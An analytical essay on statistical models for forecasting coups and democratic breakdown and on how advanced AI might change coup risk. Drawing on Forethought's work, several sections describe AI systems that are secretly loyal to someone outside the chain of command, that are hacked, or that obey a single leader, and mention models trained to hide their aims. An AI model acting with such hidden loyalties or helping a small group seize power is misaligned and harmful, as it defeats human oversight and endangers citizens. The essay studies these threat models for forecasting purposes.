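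Applying the method to coups would require treating quiet years differently. Braha treats a year without recorded unrest as missing data, because the newspaper may have failed to report unrest that occurred, so the year provides no evidence about the hidden state. That is reasonable for demonstrations in countries with little press coverage. But coup attempts rarely go unreported, and most country-years have none, so the same choice would discard nearly all the data.

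Braha suggests that forecasters could find the most probable sequence of states and then use countries' social and economic conditions to predict the switches between them. This two-step procedure treats the estimated states as known, which makes the predictions look more certain than they are. Estimating the states and the effects of these conditions together avoids the problem.

### Countries that seem immune

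Some differences in risk are so stable that it may be better to sort countries into groups than to let them switch between states. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) separates democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that could still fail but have been lucky so far. In this model, consolidated democracies have no risk of breakdown. Since we can't observe which group a surviving democracy belongs to, the model estimates the probability that it is consolidated.

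Let π be the probability that a democracy is immune, S(t) the chance that a vulnerable one survives for t years, and f(t) the probability density of its failing at t. A democracy that fails at t must have been vulnerable, so it contributes (1 − π)·f(t) to the likelihood. One that is still standing at t was either immune or vulnerable and lucky, so it contributes

π + (1 − π)·S(t).

Measured causes can affect π, the survival of the vulnerable group, or both. Statisticians call this a split-population model.

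Ignoring the split between immune and vulnerable democracies distorts the estimated risk. If half of all democracies are immune and the other half have a hazard of 5 percent a year, the average hazard falls from 2.5 to 0.6 percent over 40 years because the vulnerable ones break down and leave the sample. An analyst who fitted one constant hazard to the whole period would get 1.5 percent, which is too low for new democracies and too high for old ones. Svolik finds that earlier studies made both errors.

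Distinguishing the two groups also helps to separate the causes of consolidation from the causes of failure. A democracy's level of economic development, its type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that preceded it affect whether it consolidates. They don't affect when an unconsolidated democracy fails; the timing of failure is associated only with recessions. On these results, recessions endanger only unconsolidated democracies, so a model that estimates one average effect will be wrong about both groups.

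Svolik concludes that many existing democracies are consolidated. The evidence that their risk is zero can only be indirect, because a very low risk would produce almost the same record. Whether a democracy is immune may also depend on how it would break down. Svolik later found that risk falls with age only for coups, so an old democracy's survival through decades of possible coups is weaker evidence that it is safe from a takeover by an elected leader.

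### Forecasts of irregular leadership change

*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) used split-population models to make real forecasts. An irregular leadership change is the removal of a leader in violation of the country's laws or conventions. Coups account for 35 percent of cases, mass protests for 38 percent, and armed revolts for most of the rest. The data contain 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014 in up to 168 countries, or about one in every 580 country-months.

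The forecast for each month multiplies two estimates:

conditional hazard = unconditional hazard × probability of being at risk.

The unconditional hazard is the hazard a country would have if it were certain to be at risk. Beger and colleagues use causes that differ mainly between countries, such as income, to model the probability of being at risk, and causes that change mainly over time, such as protests, to model when an irregular change happens. In one of their models, Thailand's probability of being at risk stays at 1 throughout, so all the movement in its forecast comes from the timing part.

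They built seven models around different themes and combined them in a weighted average, giving more weight to models that had predicted well and whose predictions differed from the others'. A model of contagion from neighbouring countries received 68 percent of the weight, and a model of conflict inside the government received 29 percent. They estimated the models on data up to December 2009, used data from then to April 2012 to set the weights, and tested the combined model on the remaining 23 months.

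On the test months, the combined model had an AUROC of 0.84. Its 99.2 percent accuracy is nearly meaningless because only 8 of the 3,772 test country-months contained an irregular change, so always predicting "no change" would have been right 99.8 percent of the time. At the threshold Beger and colleagues chose, the model caught about a quarter of the irregular changes, and about half of its warnings fell within six months of one.

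The forecasts for April to September 2014 ranked Ukraine first at 28 percent, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19, Yemen at 10, Egypt at 7 and Thailand at 6. The expected number of irregular changes across the top 20 countries was only about 1.2. Thailand's Constitutional Court removed the prime minister on 7 May, the day before Beger and colleagues delivered the forecasts, and the army seized power on 22 May. Thailand's high ranking was a success, but one event isn't enough to judge whether 6 percent was the right probability.

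Sorting countries into groups with so few events is difficult. In several of the seven models, none of the variables used to predict whether a country is at risk has a statistically significant effect. One coefficient is −51.75, with a p-value of 0.52. Beger and colleagues also had to code every period that had not yet ended in an irregular change as not at risk, and they acknowledge that some of these countries may fail later. The classification also depends on how the event is defined. Latvia, Romania, Bulgaria and Greece are among the 45 cases, mostly because governments resigned under pressure, and a model of coups would probably have classified all four as immune.

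### Belonging to a group or passing through a state

In a split-population model with fixed groups, a vulnerable country stays vulnerable for the whole period, and each quiet year slightly raises the estimated probability that a country is immune. In a switching model, old evidence loses its value because the country's state may have changed since.

If the 1 and 10 percent probabilities in the earlier example belonged to fixed groups of countries, 20 quiet years would lower the probability that a country is in the dangerous group from 5 percent to 0.8 percent, and further quiet years would push it toward zero. In the switching model, the probability that the country is in the dangerous state never falls below 3.4 percent, however long it stays quiet, because the country could always have entered that state recently.

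The two models also explain Benin's failed coup attempt of December 2025 differently. It was the country's first attempt in almost 51 years. If immunity is permanent and complete, Benin must have been vulnerable all along. Under a switching model, Benin could also have been safe and recently become less so. More attempts within a few years would favour switching, while scattered single attempts in long-quiet countries would fit both explanations equally well.

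Beger and colleagues take a position between the two. They estimate the probability that each country is at risk in each month, and note that a disaster could move a country such as Canada into the at-risk group. But Canada's measured characteristics would have to change first, so the model would still classify it as immune after a change in the world that none of them captures.

### A state that has never occurred

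If AI created a new hidden state, we could not use past data to estimate how dangerous it was. Braha estimates each state's average magnitude as a weighted average over all years, where a year's weight is the probability that the country was in that state. For a state that no country has visited, every weight is zero, so the formula becomes 0/0, as does the formula for the probability of leaving the state. In a Bayesian model the calculation still works, but the posterior for both quantities is the same as the prior.

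Past data are slightly more informative about the probability of entering the new state. If the world has gone 76 years without entering it, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3.9 percent a year, or 33 percent over ten years. The bound is weak and assumes a constant probability of entry, an assumption already rejected by anyone who thinks AI would make entry possible.

A model fitted only to past states also cannot forecast a risk higher than that of its most dangerous state. In the two-state example, an analyst who was certain that the country was in the dangerous state would forecast an attempt next year with a probability of 0.81 × 0.10 + 0.19 × 0.01, or 8.3 percent. If AI raised the true probability to 40 percent, the filter would soon assign the country to the dangerous state, the closer match of the two. But however many attempts followed, the forecast could not exceed 8.3 percent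 unless the analyst re-estimated the model with the new data.

The simplest partial remedy is to assume that the new state will resemble an old one. A forecaster might use the coup rate of the 1960s and 1970s for an AI transition, reasoning that those conditions would return if the restraints on coups that developed around the end of the Cold War were lost. The hazard is then estimated from real data, but this approach assumes that AI could not make coups more frequent than they have been in the past.

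Data from other countries can help when the state is new to one country but not to all. An analyst can estimate how hazards and lengths of stay vary across countries and treat the new case as another draw from that distribution. Braha did not find differences between continents, which offers some support for doing this with unrest, but stays ranged from a few years to more than fifty, so the forecast would be very wide. For AI, the approach can be used only if some countries enter the new state before others, and it assumes that later entrants will have similar experiences. It cannot help with forecasts for the first country to enter.

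Analysts can also extend the model with covariates, assuming that a relationship estimated in the past continues outside the range of past data. Suppose the historical values of a covariate z ran from 0 to 3, the yearly probability of entering the dangerous state was 1 percent at z = 0, and the analyst wants a forecast for z = 10. If each unit of z doubles the odds of entry, the yearly probability at z = 10 is 91 percent. If each unit multiplies the odds by 1.5, it is 37 percent. At z = 3 the two versions give 7.5 and 3.3 percent, and a few dozen coups might be too few to tell which is right. Even a correct extrapolation would only predict entry into a state whose hazard we already know.

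A model can also allow for states that have not yet appeared, as Blackwell's does, but it must then draw the new state's rate from some distribution. If the analyst estimates that distribution from past states, the forecast assumes that the new state's rate comes from the same distribution as theirs, and two or three past states provide very little data on how widely those rates vary. If the analyst instead bases the distribution on an argument about AI, the forecast for the new state depends on that prior until the first years of data from that state arrive.

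## How AI could enter the model: sudden break, gradual change or no change

Such a prior has to come from an argument about what AI would change. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a detailed case for a break. The paper concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can do physical work through robots. Its case rests on three premises: seizing power has always needed many people's cooperation, such AI could do those people's work, and it could obey one person or a small group. If all three are true, the historical coup rate reflects a constraint that such AI would remove.

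### How many people a coup needs

Forethought argues that soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. But plotters don't need mass support if most people stay out of the way. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

The coup record supports this weaker version of the premise. Baker and colleagues take 839 country-years with coup activity from the Cline Center's data and classify them by how many people took part. Of the 82 with broad support, 71 ended in a successful coup. None of the 198 narrow conspiracies succeeded, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Cline Center also records plots that never became attempts. The other 559 fell in between, and 305 of them (55 percent) succeeded. Most of the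 376 successes therefore involved more than a handful of participants but no broad support.

### Whether AI could do the work

Forethought estimates that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of AI systems by 2030 if the systems become as efficient as the human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. These cost estimates don't show that anyone will be able to build such systems. In April 2025, Forethought described the necessary capabilities as far beyond those of existing AI. It reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years, and that others disagreed.

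AI also can't stand in for a disloyal regiment unless the army has already handed that regiment's work to machines. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. In the first three, the systems might obey a single leader, be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, or be hacked. These three require the army to have already deployed the systems widely. Only the fourth could bypass an army that is cautious about deploying AI. In it, a company or government agency with a large technological lead secretly builds its own weapons, without human workers who might report it.

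### Whether it would obey a few people

Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in armies and governments, and doesn't expect them to obey leaders unconditionally by default. But it worries that leaders will push for loyalty, that designers will struggle to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about the law, and that a crisis will cut testing short. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which comes first. AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but in 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover.

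Military AI could therefore be loyal to a few people, but whether it is depends on choices people have yet to make. Designers could train it to refuse illegal orders, and armies could divide control of it among several officers and buy it from several suppliers. Forethought believes that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. Machines that reliably refused illegal orders might even be a better safeguard than soldiers, whom plotters can bribe or frighten, in which case the coup hazard would fall.

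Forethought counts suppliers' terms of service among the safeguards that a government can't remove on its own, but a recent dispute suggests that they may be weaker than that implies. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, recounts that the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a national security risk in February 2026 because of usage restrictions it had placed on its military contract. Less than a day later, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran. The dispute shows that a government can put pressure on a supplier that insists on limits, although it wasn't about coups.

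### What follows if the premises hold

Even if all three premises are true, we can't infer from them how high the new rate would be. A would-be ruler's opponents might have AI too. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because different actors could keep each other in check. The size of the break therefore depends on how unequal access to AI becomes.

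Some of the effects that Forethought lists would not be breaks. AI could cause job losses and sharpen international rivalry, and such upheaval has accompanied coups and backsliding before. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies might become less accountable to its citizens, as some oil-rich governments have. A model fitted to history could handle much of this with new values of its measured causes, such as economic growth or the share of revenue that doesn't come from ordinary taxpayers. But no past case includes the replacement of human cooperation, so that effect has to enter through the parameters.

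### The case for slow change

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform economies and societies over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as language models, from developing products that use them, adopting those products, and the wider diffusion that may require new organisations, norms and laws. A sudden advance in methods doesn't remove the delays at the later stages.

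Electricity, their main historical example, took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to affect productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work. They also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Institutions have good reason to be cautious about adopting new tools. One for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

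Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and don't estimate the risk of coups. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they restate their central claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. So they don't treat a breakthrough in capabilities as evidence against their view, or a disappointing new model as evidence for it. On this account, legislatures, courts and armies would have time to adapt before the coup hazard changed much.

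The newsletter also includes the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. This makes slow adoption less reassuring, because institutions that are slow to adopt AI may be equally slow to adopt safeguards against it.

It would be especially dangerous if armies adopted AI quickly and the institutions that supervise them did not. Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception that needs separate analysis, and Sullivan explains why it might spread faster. Armies fear falling behind their rivals, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the harm from failures, and secrecy keeps outsiders from discovering mistakes. The Pentagon's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned systems. It also puts funding under review for exercises that make no meaningful use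 of AI.

Sullivan's other examples include Israeli software that helped raise the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. This is very fast adoption, but software that proposes targets doesn't replace the soldiers who would have to join or tolerate a coup. Armies have also been slow to adopt new technology. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that early laser-guided bombs worked well but spent years in limited trials and niche roles before armed forces used them widely.

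AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. The project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario with a much faster transition. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote that scenario, thinks much depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. For coups, this disagreement matters most when weapons are built in secret, since nobody then has to persuade an army to adopt anything.

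A slow change can still be very large. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. A hazard model therefore needs separate parameters for the speed and size of the change.

### Three positions in one equation

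The change-point models described earlier already provide an equation for a sudden break: the hazard is λ0 up to an unknown date τ and λ1 afterwards. For gradual change, we can make the hazard depend on A, a measure of AI capability or adoption:

λ(A) = λ0 + (λ1 − λ0) / (1 + exp(−γ(A − c))).

The hazard is close to λ0 when A is far below c, halfway between λ0 and λ1 when A equals c, and close to λ1 when A is far above c. The parameter γ determines how abrupt the change is.

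Suppose A is the percentage of the work of a country's army, police and civil service that could continue if the people in them refused to cooperate. Let the yearly hazard rise from 1 to 4 percent, with c at 50. The table gives the hazard for three values of γ.

| | A = 0 | A = 25 | A = 50 | A = 75 | A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.02 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| γ = 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
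| γ = 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

On a graph, the first row would be almost a straight line, the middle row an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply around A = 50, and the last row almost a step. For any γ, the middle four fifths of the rise happens within 2.2/γ of c, which is 22 points on either side when γ is 0.1 and about 2 points when γ is 1. In the first row the hazard is already 1.8 percent when A is zero, so λ0 is no longer the hazard without AI. An analyst who wants a gentle slope has to choose λ0 so that the curve gives the historical rate at A = 0.

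The other two positions are special cases of this equation. A very large γ produces a step when A passes c, and setting λ1 equal to λ0 produces a constant rate. The hazard will also look constant while A stays well below c, which may best represent Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the next decade or two. They expect AI to have profound effects, so a permanently constant hazard would misrepresent their view.

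Whether the change looks like a break in the historical record also depends on how fast A rises. With γ at 0.1, the middle four fifths of the change takes 22 years if A grows by 2 points a year, and a little over four years if it grows by 10. In yearly data on rare events, the faster change would be hard to tell from a jump. Forethought and Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore agree on γ and c but disagree about whether there will be a structural break. If A rises steadily, an analyst who has only the events and their dates can estimate γ multiplied by A's yearly growth, but needs a separate measure of A to know which of the two is large.

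Early data also provide very little information about where the curve will level off. With γ at 0.1, a hazard that levels off at 4 percent and has its midpoint at A = 50 is 1.14 percent when A is 20. A hazard that levels off at 23 percent and has its midpoint at A = 70 is 1.15 percent at the same point, and no realistic number of country-years could separate the two. When A is 80, they are 3.9 and 17 percent.

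The equation replaces an old hazard with a new one, but AI might instead open an additional route to power and leave the old ones unchanged, in which case the hazards would add up. If the new route added half a percentage point a year everywhere, the hazard in a coup-prone country would rise from 3 to 3.5 percent, an increase of one sixth. In the United States, on Treisman's Polity estimate, it would rise from 0.04 to 0.54 percent, more than 13 times the old value. A model that multiplies every country's hazard by the same factor can't reproduce this pattern. We should expect the pattern if soldiers' loyalty is the main protection in established democracies and AI makes that loyalty irrelevant.

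### Coups and takeovers may move in opposite directions

Many of the tools that Forethought describes would make it easier for an incumbent to carry out a takeover. Cheap AI labour would let a government fully use legal powers that it lacks the staff to exercise fully today, including surveillance and the selective prosecution of opponents. Loyal AI systems could replace officials who now leak, delay or refuse orders. The same surveillance could make a coup harder by exposing a plot among army officers.

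Takeovers and coups therefore need separate curves, each with its own c. A president can use software for surveillance, propaganda and administration without combat robots, so the takeover hazard might change first. The coup hazard could fall from 3 to 1 percent a year as surveillance spreads, then rise to 6 percent once a few officers control enough autonomous weapons to act alone. The equation above can only rise or only fall, so this path requires the sum of two such curves. An analyst who fitted a single curve to the decline would wrongly conclude that AI lowers the coup hazard permanently.

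Existing definitions would put Forethought's scenarios in different categories, so a count of coups would include only one of the three described here. The first is an incumbent takeover, in which a head of state uses exclusive access to AI to win elections, weaken his opponents and finally dissolve the legislature. The second is a coup, in which officers hack the AI system that advises the army so that it tells everyone the coup has already succeeded. In the third, the chief executive of an AI company overthrows the government with small drones. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup would exclude this because he is neither a soldier nor a state official.

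### What A should measure

The easiest measures of A to find are of AI capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the trend in its index of AI capabilities broke in April 2024. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, and its estimate of how quickly that length doubles depends on the period it uses. Neither result gives a date for a break in political risk.

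A break in a trend changes how fast A grows, but A itself doesn't jump. Suppose an index stands at 100, its growth speeds up from 5 points a year to 10, and the political hazard changes when the index reaches about 200. The index will reach 200 in ten years instead of twenty, but in the year of the break the hazard is the same as it would have been without the break. A change-point test on coups that used the date of the break in capabilities would check for a change ten years too early.

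The same γ would also imply very different political forecasts depending on the scale used for capability. If the length of tasks doubles at regular intervals, it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an ever steeper curve on an ordinary one. The capability data do not show which scale is right for coups.

Capability is also a poor guide to use. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this was very little evidence of its ability to practise law. In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan suggests measuring capabilities with benchmarks, products with trials involving professionals, and adoption and its effects with surveys and economic indicators. Even measures of adoption can differ widely. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent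 of working hours.

For coups and takeovers, AI adoption matters most in armies, police forces and civil services, because their members can now protect a government or restrain it by refusing to cooperate. A useful version of A would combine how much of their work can continue without human cooperation with how few people control that work. An army in which machines do 60 percent of the work, but ten commanders must approve any large operation, may be safer than one in which machines do 30 percent and one person controls them.

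Adoption also has a statistical advantage because it differs between countries. Every country faces roughly the same frontier of AI capability in a given year, so an index of that frontier can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changes worldwide at the same time, such as weaker international pressure against coups. If the hazard rises first in the countries whose security forces automate first, that is much better evidence that AI is responsible. The main difficulty in measuring adoption is secrecy. Sullivan notes that parts of the Pentagon's AI strategy are in classified annexes, and less open governments will publish even less.

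### What earlier technologies changed

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that weapons able to strike accurately from a distance made mass armies less desirable in the late twentieth. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, often seen as the start of mass mobilisation, was a turning point.

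This history favours a smooth transition over a step, since states built railways over decades. It also shows that a break may not fall on a famous date, and that a later technology can reverse the effect of an earlier one. But the size of an army is only one influence on the risk of a coup, and even the smaller armies of the late twentieth century were made up of people who could refuse an order.

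Digital surveillance and censorship provide a closer comparison. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) found in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that dictatorships that used these tools more faced a lower risk of protest. These governments also tended to use more physical violence, so the technology seems to have made their security forces more effective without replacing them. The finding fits the idea that AI will protect incumbents, but it is not a precedent for rulers who can do without security forces altogether. Governments that invest heavily in surveillance may also differ in other ways that discourage protest, so the tools may not fully explain the lower risk.

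### When people respond to the change

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that relationships estimated from past behaviour can fail when policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy (the Lucas critique). Suppose armies with well-paid officers have staged fewer coups in the past. A government that starts to replace officers with AI can't rely on this relationship, because its officers might stage a coup while they still command troops, however well it pays them. The coup hazard could then be highest in the middle of the transition, a pattern that neither a step nor a smooth rise allows.

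Lucas's remedy was to model what people respond to, such as their incentives and information, and work out how their behaviour changes when these change. These underlying quantities are the model's primitives. The global-games model of coups that Baker and colleagues estimated in 2026 has three: the benefit of a successful coup to those who join it, the strength of the government, and the accuracy of potential participants' information about that strength.

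They use data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. An attempt takes place in a country-year if the benefit b is positive. Since b is the sum of a prediction from measured causes and a normally distributed random term, the probability of an attempt is Φ(prediction), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an attempt begins, each person decides whether to join. Joining a failed attempt costs 1, so someone who thinks it will succeed with probability P expects to gain

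P · b − (1 − P).

This is zero when P = 1/(1 + b), so people will accept a lower chance of success when the benefit is larger. When their information is almost exact, a coup attempt succeeds if the government's strength θ, the share of potential participants who must join to bring it down, is at most b/(1 + b). Raising the benefit from 1 to 3 raises this limit from half of potential participants to three quarters.

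Baker and colleagues then change one primitive at a time and recalculate the history of 398 coups in the countries and years with complete data. If the world had been one standard deviation more democratic, about 7 points on the Polity scale, there would have been 7 percent fewer coups, because democracy lowers the estimated benefit. Weaker governments would not change the number of attempts, but some failed attempts would have succeeded. More accurate information would have little effect on the number of attempts or successes, though it would roughly halve the rate of coordination errors, such as failed coups that nearly everyone joined. The data include only three such failures, so this estimate is very uncertain. Baker and colleagues call these exercises illustrations because in reality changing one primitive would also affect the others.

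None of the exercises concerns AI, but the model can represent Forethought's argument. Suppose AI does the work of a fraction f of the potential participants. A coup then succeeds if the share of people who join, plus f, is at least the government's strength, θ, which is equivalent to lowering θ by f. In the simplest version of the model, without measured causes, about 45 percent of attempts succeed. If AI did the work of half the potential participants, the success rate would be about 64 percent, and if it did the work of all of them, about 80 percent.

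The number of attempts would not change, which is hard to believe. This result follows from assuming that attempts depend only on the benefit and not on the chance of success. In Goemans and Marinov's simpler model, a plotter weighs both. They set the chance of success at 0.5, and an attempt under Western pressure is worth 0.25, so only plotters who value the status quo at less than 0.25 would act. If AI raised the chance of success to 0.64 and the chance of then holding on to power to 0.8, an attempt would be worth 0.51. Many more plotters would try, and those who succeeded would keep power instead of calling elections. These inputs are invented, but a forecast that allows for only one of the two effects will understate the change.

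The model's treatment of information is another weak point. Baker and colleagues assume that each person's signal is right on average and that the errors are independent. In Forethought's scenario of a hacked advice system, every officer receives the same false message that the coup has already succeeded. To represent this, the model would need an error shared by all the officers and chosen by the plotters; changing the amount of noise would not be enough.

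The Lucas critique also partly applies to this model. Even after accounting for income, growth, democracy and the age of the political regime, Baker and colleagues need a time trend to fit the decline in attempts. By itself, that trend would lower the yearly chance of an attempt from 8 percent to about 3.5 percent over thirty years. Nobody knows what the trend stands for, so it could continue, stop or reverse during an AI transition.

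Comparing countries that adopt more and less AI could also give a misleading estimate of its effect on coups. Governments adopt coup-proofing measures, such as rival armed units that watch each other, to protect themselves. Yet in the estimates by Baker and colleagues, governments with more of these measures are weaker, and adding one standard deviation of coup-proofing produces 15 percent more successful coups. They suggest that governments in danger adopt more of it. Governments that fear their own officers will have the same reason to buy loyal AI, so countries that automate their security forces could have more coups even if automation makes each of them safer.

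## Forecasting when the new state has never been observed

No country has yet experienced whatever risk of coups or democratic breakdown AI might bring, so a forecaster who expects a structural break has to assume how soon it will come and how high the risk will be afterward. A short formula turns these assumptions into a probability and shows which one matters most.

### A forecast with one future break

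Let λ0 be the yearly hazard before the break and λ1 the yearly hazard after it. The break arrives at a rate of β a year, happens once and is permanent. A country can get through T years without an event in two ways.

It may see neither a break nor an event. Both have to stay away for the whole period, which has a probability of exp(−(λ0+β)T).

Or the break comes after s years, and the country survives s years at the old hazard and T − s years at the new one. For a given s, the probability density of this is β·exp(−βs)·exp(−λ0s)·exp(−λ1(T−s)). Adding it up over every s from 0 to T, and including the first case, gives the chance of no event by year T:

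exp(−(λ0+β)T) + β·exp(−λ1T)·(1 − exp(−(λ0+β−λ1)T)) / (λ0+β−λ1).

If λ1 happens to equal λ0 + β, the second term is β·T·exp(−λ1T).

With the invented values λ0 = 0.001, λ1 = 0.02, β = 0.1 and T = 10, the average wait for the break is ten years and the break multiplies the hazard by 20. The first term is 0.364 and the second is 0.561, so the chance of an event within ten years is 1 − 0.925, or 7.5 percent. A constant hazard of 0.001 gives 1.0 percent.

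On average, 6.3 of the ten years fall before the break and 3.7 after it. Multiplying each by its hazard gives an approximate risk of 0.006 + 0.074, or 8.0 percent, slightly above the exact 7.5 percent. More than nine tenths of the risk comes from the years after the break, for which there are no data.

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the ten-year forecast.

| Input | One tenth of its value | Value above | Ten times its value |
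|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard before the break, λ0 | 6.9% | 7.5% | 12.7% |
| Rate at which the break arrives, β | 1.8% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| Hazard after the break, λ1 | 1.4% | 7.5% | 40.5% |

The forecast depends most on λ1 and least on λ0, the only input we can estimate from history. Raising β alone can lift the forecast to at most 18 percent, which is what it would be if the break had already happened.

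A break could also make coups rarer. If λ1 is one twentieth of λ0, the ten-year forecast is 0.65 percent, and if the break removes all risk, it is 0.63 percent. Even that lowers the forecast by less than half a percentage point, while a dangerous break can raise it by tens of points. A forecaster who thinks the break is equally likely to multiply the hazard by 20 or divide it by 20 should forecast 4.1 percent, four times the constant-hazard forecast.

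Uncertainty about the size of a dangerous break has a similar effect. If λ1 is equally likely to be 0.002, 0.02 or 0.2, the forecast is the average of the three results in the last row of the table, or 16 percent. Four fifths of that comes from the highest value. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether the forecaster considers 0.2 a serious possibility than on how carefully they estimate anything else.

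### Learning from earlier breaks

If a series has broken several times, those breaks are evidence about the next one. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, use this evidence through a hierarchical prior. They start from Chib's change-point model, in which each segment between breaks has its own parameters. They assume that these parameters are draws from one common distribution, whose centre and spread they estimate from the segments. The parameters after a new break are another draw from that distribution. The lengths of past segments likewise inform the chance of a new break, so forecasters need not assume that the current segment will last forever.

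They tried the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. The data from 1947 to 1997 contained six breaks. From December 1997, they forecast each of the next sixty months, with a typical error (the root mean squared error) of 1.36 percentage points. The error was 2.06 points for a model fitted to the whole history without breaks and 2.00 points for one fitted to the latest five years. Another break seems to have occurred around the end of 2000. Over the next two years, the actual rate was in the outer tails of the forecast that assumed no new breaks about two thirds of the time, but never in the outer tails of the forecast that allowed for them.

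This is encouraging, but all sixty forecasts concern one series and start from the same month, so they amount to little more than a single test. Most of the priors could vary widely without much effect on the results, but too tight a prior on the spread forced the segments to look alike.

*The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) describes a variant by Koop and Potter that centres the distribution for the new parameters on their latest value instead of the average over all segments. For coups, this choice could change even the direction of the forecast. Goemans and Marinov counted 5.4 successful coups a year before 1991 and 3.1 afterwards. Centring on the average would put the next rate a little above four, predicting a rise, while Koop and Potter's variant would centre it on 3.1.

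Koop and Potter also prefer a Poisson distribution for the length of a segment, which allows the most probable year for the break to come later. With a constant β, it is always the next year. If the average wait is still ten years but follows a Poisson distribution, the expected number of post-break years in the next ten falls from 3.7 to 1.2, and the forecast in the earlier example falls from 7.5 to about 3 percent. A forecaster who thinks AI needs years of military adoption before it can change the coup hazard should prefer this version.

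The history of coups provides little information for either version because it contains so few breaks. The fall from 5.4 to 3.1 is 0.56 in natural logarithms. If breaks follow a normal distribution around zero and this was a typical one, 95 percent of breaks would leave the rate between a third and three times its old value, and a twentyfold rise would be practically impossible. But one break is very weak evidence of what is typical. The 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.25 to 18, and at the upper end an ordinary break would multiply or divide the rate by tens of millions. Bauwens and colleagues point out that when the spread is this uncertain, the centre of the distribution hardly matters.

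Data on many countries doesn't solve the problem. If a hundred countries changed together in 1991 because the Soviet Union collapsed, they provide only one example of a break.

Even a long list of past political breaks might be a poor guide to an AI transition. The hierarchical prior assumes that the next break comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. The break around 1991 changed how outside powers treated coup leaders, who still needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI removes that need, we can infer little from past coup rates about how high the rate could go. Earlier breaks are still a useful check. A forecaster who assumes a twentyfold rise is predicting a change far larger than the best-documented one and should be able to give a reason.

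### What Davidson's 10 percent implies

When past breaks don't help predict what follows a new one, the forecaster can use a subjective prior for the hazard after the break. According to Pesaran and colleagues, Maheu and Gordon used a subjective prior like this in a method for economic data. For coups, the prior could come from an expert.

The available numerical forecast is a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years. It appears in the summary on a podcast page, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*, but the summary doesn't specify a country. The interview first appeared as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). In it, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, called the risk high and guessed "10% or something" for the United States. Ignoring AI, he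 would have said about 2 percent based on existing political trends. Asked about the next five years, he said there was a risk but gave no number.

In another interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he again gave 10 percent for the United States, this time without a time limit, and called the number "very made up". Taken literally, the two answers agree only if nearly all the risk falls within 30 years, but both are probably rough guesses.

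Davidson's 10 percent chance over 30 years implies an average hazard of −ln(0.9)/30, or 0.0035 a year. His 2 percent chance without AI implies 0.0007, so on his numbers AI multiplies the average hazard by about five. Whether the higher figure is alarming or reassuring depends on the comparison. It is below Treisman's Freedom House estimate of 0.006 for all forms of democratic breakdown in the United States, which takes no account of AI, but almost nine times Treisman's Polity estimate.

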